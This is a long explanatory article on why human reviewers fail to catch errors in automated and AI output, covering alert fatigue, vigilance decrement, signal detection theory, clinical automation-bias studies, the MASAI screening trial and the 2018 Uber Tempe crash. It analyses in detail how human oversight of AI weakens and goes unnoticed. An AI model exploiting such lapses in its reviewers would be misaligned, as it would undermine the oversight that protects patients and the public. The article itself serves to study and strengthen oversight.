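In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate two explanations for alert fatigue, overload (doctors have too many messages to sort) and desensitisation (an alert loses its effect as it becomes familiar). Using records from 112 clinicians in and around New York, they found that the likelihood of accepting a clinical reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit and by 10% for each five-point increase in the percentage of repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a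 clinician saw made no difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. The drug alerts were less informative because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for a further fall.

These results fit overload better than desensitisation, while the shrinking response times in Singapore seem to fit desensitisation. But most of the Singapore alerts were also repeats, so a hospital could act on both studies by removing repeats, whichever mechanism is at work. Better timing would also help. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one clinician explained that they open a chart with a specific goal, so an alert about something else is not a priority at that moment.

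### Mackworth's clock

Hospital logs mix what doctors believe about alerts with the state of their attention. Laboratory experiments can separate these better.

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators missed German submarines. In his experiment, published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small jumps, about one per second, and had to press a button when it made a double jump, which happened rarely and at irregular times. Their performance had dropped by about 10% to 15% after the first half hour of the two-hour session. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* notes that later experiments found it after as little as five minutes, depending on the demands of the task.

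Psychologists still disagree about why attention declines over time. Resource depletion theories, as *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* calls them, hold that watching is demanding and stressful work that uses up a limited mental supply. Boredom theories hold that the task offers too little to do, so the mind wanders. Another possibility is that observers see as well as before but become less willing to report a signal. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate* that researchers cannot use the detection rate alone to distinguish a loss of ability from a drop in willingness to report.

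Signal detection theory was built to make this distinction. It assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence, which varies from event to event, and that the observer reports a signal when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. The theory uses two rates. Hits are the share of real signals that the observer reports, and false alarms are the share of non-signals that the observer reports by mistake. The observer's sensitivity is

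d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The criterion is

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)],

and a higher c means a more reluctant observer. These invented figures show two different ways for the detection rate to fall from 85% to 70%:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 85% | 5% | 2.7 | 0.3 |
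| Later, if only reluctance rises | 70% | 1.6% | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Later, if sensitivity falls | 70% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

A rest might restore lost sensitivity. It would do much less for a reluctant observer, who has learned that signals are rare.

The same arithmetic applies to the human check. Doctors in the simulated intensive-care ward stopped 83% of dangerous doses and 29% of safe ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. Dangerous doses were common there, so it made sense to refuse readily. If the same doctors worked with an AI that was almost always right, and became reluctant enough to stop only 2% of safe doses, they would stop about 29% of dangerous ones at the same d′. Their ability to tell dangerous doses from safe ones would be unchanged, but their catch rate would fall by roughly two thirds.

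### Why people miss rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist who studies visual search, and his colleagues found this kind of shift in the laboratory. Volunteers searched for targets in cluttered images, some of which resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed a far larger share of the targets when only 1% or 2% of the images contained one than when half did, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In experiments the group published in 2007, the volunteers' sensitivity stayed about the same while their criterion shifted, and several attempts to make them adopt a better criterion failed.

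Part of this shift is rational. An observer who counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad should demand evidence 99 times as strong when targets appear in 1% of cases as when they appear in half. But a missed bomb is far worse than an unnecessary bag search, and a missed overdose is far worse than a second look at a chart, so screeners and doctors should act on much weaker evidence than they would if they were only minimising the number of mistakes. However, they learn mostly about false alarms at work, because they experience every one and may never hear about a miss.

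Doctors learn to dismiss drug-safety alerts because most are wrong, much as they learn to sign a good AI assistant's drafts because most are right. Either way, the usual response is correct nearly every time, and the doctor's check exists for the rare case when it is wrong.

### What carries over to reading AI output all day

The timing of Mackworth's decline probably doesn't apply to people who read AI output. His volunteers had about a second to notice a signal, and they knew exactly what it looked like. People who read AI output can pause, go back and look things up. They also have something to think about, which makes the work less monotonous but more tiring. Supervising a car that steers itself is much more like Mackworth's task.

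The low-prevalence effect more plausibly applies to people checking AI output. It depends on what people expect, not on a moving pointer, and Wolfe's volunteers missed targets in still images that they could examine at their own pace. People reading reliable output would likewise come to expect few errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the small groups fixed hidden defects far less often after a correct task than right after a visible failure, as this account predicts.

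Errors in text can also be harder to detect than the signals in the laboratory tasks. A double jump always looks the same, but a mistake in a document can take a form the reader has never seen, and fluent wording can hide it. The reader's d′ may therefore be low from the start. In that case no criterion works well, because a strict reader rejects much good work and a lenient one passes most of the errors.

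There is little direct evidence on people who review language-model output for hours, and much of the discussion consists of advice. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop* describes a reviewer who reaches the fortieth AI proposal of the day at 16:30 and clicks approve because it looks like the previous 39. The article warns of measurable losses of attention within fifteen minutes, or five under heavy demands. Those figures come from monitoring tasks, so they are a reason to test whether the same losses occur in document review.

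In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall, an AI specialist at George Washington University, worries about errors that occur once in 10,000 cases or once in a million. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each output sees 160 in an eight-hour day. At one error in 10,000, that reviewer would see an error about once every three months of full-time work. Even the most conscientious reviewer would probably stop searching for errors that rare.

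### Remedies and their results

Software that warns doctors is worth having despite the overrides. The review *Making Healthcare Safer IV* found moderately strong evidence that prescribing software with such warnings reduces medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents harm to patients. Van der Sijs cites a US study in which errors fell by 81%, but only after staff had spent four and a half years measuring and analysing errors and adjusting the software. The alerts were not the only cause of the fall, because the software also made orders legible.

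Tiering, or ranking alerts by severity and presenting them differently, has produced the most striking result. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison of two hospitals with the same service for checking drug interactions. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital whose software sorted alerts by severity, compared with 34% at the other. The two hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the 100% rate could also mean that the software did not allow anyone to override the most severe alerts. Telling doctors how serious an alert is may not be enough. When van der Sijs added the level of seriousness to the text of alerts, doctors were better informed but overrode more of them.

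A hospital can also show fewer alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where one combination of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for 49.8% of the 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of the total, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of them. Fixing a single rule could therefore remove many unhelpful alerts. Switching off an alert entirely is riskier, because one that a kidney specialist finds useless may tell a surgeon something new. Van der Sijs asked doctors and hospital pharmacists whether the hospital could safely switch off 24 interaction alerts that doctors often overrode, and found few opportunities to do so.

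Shorter shifts address the decline in attention over time. Mackworth's findings led the British Air Force to sharply cut the length of its radar watches. *The vigilance decrement* describes an early experiment in which responses slowed during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes and improved after an interruption. Breaks are easy to arrange, and reviewers of AI output would probably benefit from them too. But a reviewer returns from a break still believing that errors are rare, so breaks are unlikely to undo the low-prevalence effect.

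Adding a second reviewer can make oversight less reliable. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop* cites a monitoring study in which pairs of people without individual feedback detected fewer automation failures than people working alone, apparently because each relied on the other.

Planted test items address both the belief and the lack of feedback. Airports use software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage and then tells the screeners whether they noticed. The screeners encounter more targets, learn about their misses and never know whether the next bag is a test. Wolfe's 2007 experiments support this approach. When targets were rare, volunteers kept a good criterion for reporting them if they had short bursts of retraining with common targets and full feedback. In American Banker's article, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends that companies plant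 errors in AI output in the same way and share the anonymized results with the whole team. The effect of this on reviewers has not yet been measured.

Even if planted errors did not sharpen doctors' attention, they would let a hospital estimate how many real errors doctors miss, which override logs cannot do. Suppose a hospital plants 50 errors among its AI drafts and the doctors catch 30, or 60%. If they also find 12 real errors in the same period, there were probably about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 real errors, about eight of which they missed. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%, and the estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. The hospital also needs a reliable way to withdraw every planted error after the doctor signs, or the test itself could injure a patient.

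Such measurements would also show who should review. In the Singapore data, stable differences between doctors accounted for about 72% of the variation in dismissals that the other factors did not explain. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop* cites a study of bail decisions in which most judges who overrode an algorithm's risk score did worse than the algorithm, while a smaller group did measurably better. The article recommends giving high-stakes reviews to people who have shown they review well, whatever their job title.

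## Doctors shown wrong advice by AI

Medical researchers have several times run experiments in which they give doctors cases with advice from an AI, make some of the advice wrong, and count how often the doctors follow the wrong advice. The doctor always makes the final decision, so the results bear directly on the approval arrangement. A hospital that planted errors in its AI drafts would be repeating this experiment on its own staff.

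Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on the BI-RADS scale, which sorts images by how strongly they suggest cancer. The radiologists believed that a new AI system had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

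| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a hospital could not tell from ordinary results which radiologists could resist a wrong one. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was, an error that can send healthy women for further tests.

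The drop is probably a poor estimate of what happens in a clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on these readings. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every image, so the experiment does not show what they would have scored alone. On the other hand, frequent errors ought to make readers more suspicious, as frequent targets do in visual search. Readers in a clinic would see few errors, so they may be less suspicious.

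In a smaller experiment that did include unaided reading, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at those cases less often and for less time. They made errors of omission, taking the absence of AI marks as a reason to search less. Sánchez considers the result preliminary because the study was small and its test set contained unusually many AI errors.

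General warnings to doctors about AI do not seem to be enough. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. The researchers put serious errors into the advice on three cases for about half of the physicians, who then reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped a little. Doctors are not especially gullible about machines, since the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

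Some experts keep to their own judgment when the AI is wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without an AI that sometimes marked harmless features. On scans with these false marks, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times, though they were already suspicious in the other 11, and there were very few of these readers.

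### How far pathologists moved towards the AI

With most medical advice, a doctor can move part of the way towards it instead of simply accepting or refusing it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. The percentage matters because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells and can miss a mutation if there are fewer. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The estimates came from a working AI system, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

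The usual measure of influence is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, they have given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of this measure that always lies between 0 and 1, and found an average of 0.51. The experts gave the AI's estimates about as much weight as their own earlier ones, an effect known as anchoring.

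Moving halfway towards the AI's estimate can be sensible, since the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. The experts' average distance from the reference answer fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had only ten seconds per image. They also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, but by less.

In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, an expert moved their estimate across the 25% threshold that decides the test, to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a wrong judgement and 38 overturned a right one, even though the AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average.

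Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. The rate is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone, so the AI's wrong estimates must have misled experts more than 7% of the time. However, the 7% could overstate the AI's effect, because no group repeated the task without AI, and some experts might have changed their minds over two weeks anyway. The ten-second limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 points, compared with 19 without the limit.

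Experience reduced the experts' reliance on the AI. They were more confident when they had its help, and those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. This resembles the misplaced confidence of the participants in *Looks Fine to Me*.

The reference answers are human judgements. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, notes that experienced specialists classify borderline cells in bone marrow images differently. If a model gives one cell type a probability of 52% and shows only that type's name, the doctor can't see how uncertain the classification was. Gitau prefers that the model show its uncertainty, or give no answer and refer the case to an expert. This would direct attention to the uncertain cases, but not to those in which the model gives a wrong answer a high probability.

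### A system that stopped working

In a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, researchers made the AI less accurate while doctors were using it, whereas its quality had stayed constant in the earlier experiments. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes how 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI that was right 90% of the time, then 60%, then 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

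The AI was always wrong in the last block, so physicians could answer correctly only by overriding it. They rejected more than half of the wrong answers, a real but weak check on a system that had failed completely. Only 12.5% said without prompting that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

According to a commentary that Duke Health's *Comment* summarises, meaningful oversight requires knowledge of the system, among other things. The heart-sound trial suggests that doctors do not reliably gain this knowledge by using a system. A hospital is better placed to gain it because it can compare thousands of outputs with patients' outcomes.

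The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, shows how long a failure can last if nobody makes that comparison. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that a study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who saw one alert at a time could not have calculated either rate.

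### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing procedures make people think before they can accept advice. The best known requires them to make a decision before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several such procedures on people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals with AI advice. The procedures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the advice did. But participants liked the most effective designs least, which is a problem for hospitals that want doctors to keep using them.

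The doctors in the simulated intensive-care ward also decided first and did well, but that study did not test the effect of the order separately.

In the heart-sound trial, one group of physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve their performance. In the last block they scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 48 physicians in the trial, some of that gap could be chance, so the trial is better evidence that forming a view first failed to help than that it does harm. The setting was also artificial. The trial tested a single skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail as abruptly as the AI did in the trial.

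Two features of the trial might explain the result. First, the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and pictures in the last block, which probably weakened the physicians' own judgement as well, and an early judgement can protect a doctor only if it is sound. Second, a wrong name for a heart sound can look as plausible as the right one, so deciding first may help more with extreme errors like those in the simulated ward.

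Besides taking time, deciding first may make it harder for a doctor to give up a wrong answer when the AI is right.

Explanations are the other common remedy, but Sánchez doubts they help much. Most methods produce a rationale after the model has made its prediction, which can increase trust without helping the doctor tell good advice from bad. The pathologists' screens showed the cells the AI had detected and example images to explain its estimate, but the pathologists still moved halfway toward that estimate.

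### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence for doctors working with AI comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's national breast-screening programme. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sent each mammogram to either one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. If two people read every standard examination, the AI group averaged about 1.1 human readings per examination, so most women in that group had only one human reader.

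The eye-tracking result is a reason to worry about this, because if readers search less where the AI has marked nothing, one reader and an AI might both miss a cancer that a second human would have found. Such a cancer would later appear as an interval cancer, one that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the trial's final analysis, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI arrangement no worse if it could not plausibly have raised the rate by more than 20%. The ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, just below the limit of 1.20. The trial therefore shows that AI did not raise the rate by much, but it does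 not show that AI lowered it.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity needs some care. It is the share of all these cancers that screening found, so

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%,

and most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers in the 6.4. If some of them would never have harmed anyone, which is called overdiagnosis, the figure flatters the AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues against this because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

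Dratsch and colleagues showed that radiologists follow wrong advice from AI, and the MASAI trial showed that radiologists with AI can do better than radiologists without it. Both can be true if the AI is right often enough. MASAI measured how well radiologists and AI performed together, but not how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

That arrangement had several advantages. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps when the task is narrow and the output points to something the doctor can easily check, such as a marked area on a scan. The AI's sorting of examinations may matter as much. When fewer than seven women in 1,000 have a detectable cancer, readers are especially prone to the low-prevalence effect. The AI sends the more suspicious examinations to two readers, so cancer is less rare among the examinations they both read, and their time goes where a second opinion is most useful.

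### When the AI is better than its reviewer

MASAI had no group of women whose mammograms only an AI read, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the machine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, examined this question across 106 experiments, most of them outside medicine. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required choosing between options, as most human checks do.

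Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some using only the usual references and others also using GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians prompted the model badly, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted those ideas, but they did not test these explanations.

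The gap has since widened on some tasks. MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that *Science* described in October 2026, simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and choose tests. Researchers tested it on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced this benchmark, in which the system or doctor must ask questions and order tests, another language model releases the findings one at a time, and each case ends with a final diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO scored 83% and generalist physicians with reference materials scored 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

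An earlier version of the comparison, with 21 physicians, was less fair to the physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that they could not use textbooks or consult colleagues. The 2026 comparison addressed only the objection about textbooks. Park (2026), in the Korean news outlet iNews24, reports that textbooks and web searches raised the physicians' score from 22% to 36%. Park also cites the technology site TechCrunch's point that specialists or teams would normally handle such cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that a simulation cannot show what happens to patients.

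The study compared the AI with doctors and did not ask doctors to review the AI's answers. The two scores still indicate what a reviewer would be up against. Suppose that the AI and the doctor make their mistakes independently. Out of 100 of the hard cases, there would be about:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 30 | 53 |
| AI wrong | 6 | 11 |

A doctor who accepts every answer gets 83 cases right, and one who always prefers their own gets 36. The human check can add at most the six cases in which only the doctor is right. If the doctor insists on their own answer in a share *x* of those six, and in a share *y* of the 53 in which only the AI is right, the override helps only when

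6*x* > 53*y*.

To break even, the doctor must therefore be almost nine times as likely to insist when right as when wrong. A doctor who insists half the time when right and a fifth of the time when wrong gains three cases and loses about 11. For the emergency cases, the required ratio is about four and a half.

This supports the critics described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, who argue that a human reviewer adds noise when the AI is consistently better. If the AI and the doctor get the same hard cases wrong, the group of cases in which only the doctor is right is smaller than six. But the calculation depends on the benchmark, in which the doctor and the AI see the same case file. On a ward, the doctor also has information from outside the file, which makes that group larger. This is the best argument for letting doctors override an AI that reasons better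 than they do.

The doctor can also order another test or call a specialist, which is much less harmful than wrongly replacing the diagnosis. Diagnostic accuracy is measured by counting all mistakes equally, but the mistakes that matter most under a duty of care are those that would injure the patient.

Clinics can leave out the specialist's check when the task is narrow enough. Sánchez cites a trial of a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease with no specialist reading the images. Among 900 people, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, meeting targets the US Food and Drug Administration had accepted beforehand. Because the trial measured the system alone, its results don't depend on a guess about how often a specialist would catch the system's errors.

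For most AI tools, the doctor remains responsible, and the law does not make it easier to override the tool's advice. According to Sánchez, a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

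### Losing the skill to check

Using an AI tool may also weaken a doctor's ability to catch errors. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI that marks possible adenomas on the screen helps doctors find them during the procedure. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the AI and 40.4% without it. In another, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%.

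Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. The *International AI Safety Report* cites this as a fall of "about 6%", which is six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate.

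Sánchez's main criticism is that the study was not randomised. The patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones, and the season or some other change at the centres may have affected the rate. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but the confidence interval is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and three months is too short to tell whether the loss lasts. The study also cannot show that the doctors lost skill, because they may simply have searched less hard without AI. Sánchez found no other study that measured the effect directly.

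If the loss is real, it matters most when the system is off or misses something, because that is when the human check has to work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that professionals who use AI should regularly practise without it, as pilots fly without autopilot. But if AI finds adenomas in an extra 9 to 14 patients per 100, as in the two trials, doctors who perform 100 colonoscopies without it to stay in practice would miss adenomas in roughly that many more patients. Practising on recorded cases would avoid this, if the skill carries over to patients.

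## The 2018 Uber test-car death in Tempe

In most of those experiments the doctors had time to think, and nothing happened until they decided. A person supervising a self-driving car has neither advantage, because the car keeps going unless they step in. The ride-hailing company Uber relied on such people when it tested self-driving cars on public roads. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it.

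The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates transport accidents to prevent future ones and does not assign fault or liability. It had unusually good evidence about the Tempe crash because the car recorded what its software computed and a camera filmed the operator. The NTSB's final report is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

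### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, laser sensors (lidar), radar and cameras. The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually had the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as standing still.

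The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes two weaknesses in this method. The software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, as Herzberg was. It could still have predicted her path from her movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Whenever an object's class changed, the software also discarded its tracking history and treated it as newly detected.

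| Seconds before impact | Speed | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
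| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's way |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but until 1.2 seconds before impact the car's software always predicted that she would either stand still or travel with the traffic, as if it had no record of her earlier positions.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass to the right of what it treated as a stationary object. That plan stopped working 0.3 seconds later, when the software predicted that a bicycle would be fully in the car's path. It then withheld braking for one second, a period Uber called "action suppression". With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds after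 the impact. The car had slowed by a few miles per hour before the impact, mainly because it was approaching a right turn on its route.

### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 0.71 g (7 metres per second squared) or braking that built up faster than a set limit. It then followed three steps:

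1. Hold back braking for one second, while the software checks the hazard and looks for another path, and the operator has a chance to take over.
2. If the hazard remains and braking within the limits would prevent the collision, brake up to the limits.
3. If braking within the limits would not prevent the collision, sound an alert and slow down gradually.

The car would therefore brake hard to prevent a crash but not to make an unavoidable one less severe, although a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slower impact. The NTSB calls the operator the "primary countermeasure" in such emergencies. Vasquez was supposed to recognise the danger herself, because the software gave no alert when the one-second wait began.

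Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms. Software still in development often detects hazards that do not exist, and a car that reacts to each of them makes needless violent manoeuvres. The fear was reasonable, because sudden braking makes rear-end collisions more likely. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of Uber's car. The records do not show that sudden braking caused any of these collisions.

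In signal detection terms, Uber raised the software's criterion for braking, accepting more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. This trade is sensible if somebody else catches the misses. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause before braking could be technically reasonable, but it found that the pause, combined with a design that did not brake merely to soften an impact, removed layers of protection.

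Uber's limits on braking mattered more than the one-second pause. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the software detected the emergency. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet. Immediate full braking might have stopped it just in time, or at least made the impact much slower. But Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would have hit her at about 35 mph even without the pause. By that point, avoiding the crash depended almost entirely on the operator, who had received no warning.

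The Volvo came with systems that warn of a collision and brake automatically, including for pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered Volvo's systems incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its own systems switched on. The car warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. It avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. Still, the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-enacted the crash.

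Uber changed all of this before it resumed testing in December 2018. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also dropped action suppression, let the car brake hard to soften an impact, quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could build up, and kept Volvo's safety systems on. By Uber's account, when it ran the crash data through the new software, the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than four seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash.

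Uber ran this test on its own software, using a crash it had already studied, so the result is little evidence of how the software would handle a different surprise. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after the changes, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Its original fear of false alarms may have been justified at 45 mph.

### One operator and the same loop

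Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking easier and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. A second person in the car might have seen the hazard and would certainly have seen Vasquez's phone.

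The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes the operators' work. Uber had 254 operators, 16 supervisors and 40 cars in Tempe. Vasquez worked four nights a week, from 4 p.m. to 2:30 a.m. She had spent 152 hours supervising cars in self-driving mode and had driven the 11.2-mile loop where the crash happened 73 times. Uber's fleet had covered that route about 50,000 times. These conditions strongly favor automation complacency and the vigilance decrement.

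Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. On the previous lap she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its records show no interaction.

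About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert because it was about to switch itself off, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. That was a routine handover, so it doesn't show how fast she would have reacted to a person in the road. It does suggest that a warning several seconds before the crash could have helped even an operator who was watching television. But the software could not warn of a danger it had failed to predict, and when it finally predicted one, Uber's design delayed its response.

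Uber could have discovered Vasquez's phone use, because a camera in the car filmed the operator. Supervisors rarely watched the footage, usually only after someone reported a violation. These few checks still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. Uber had given her a bonus for the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, apparently without checking whether she was monitoring the road.

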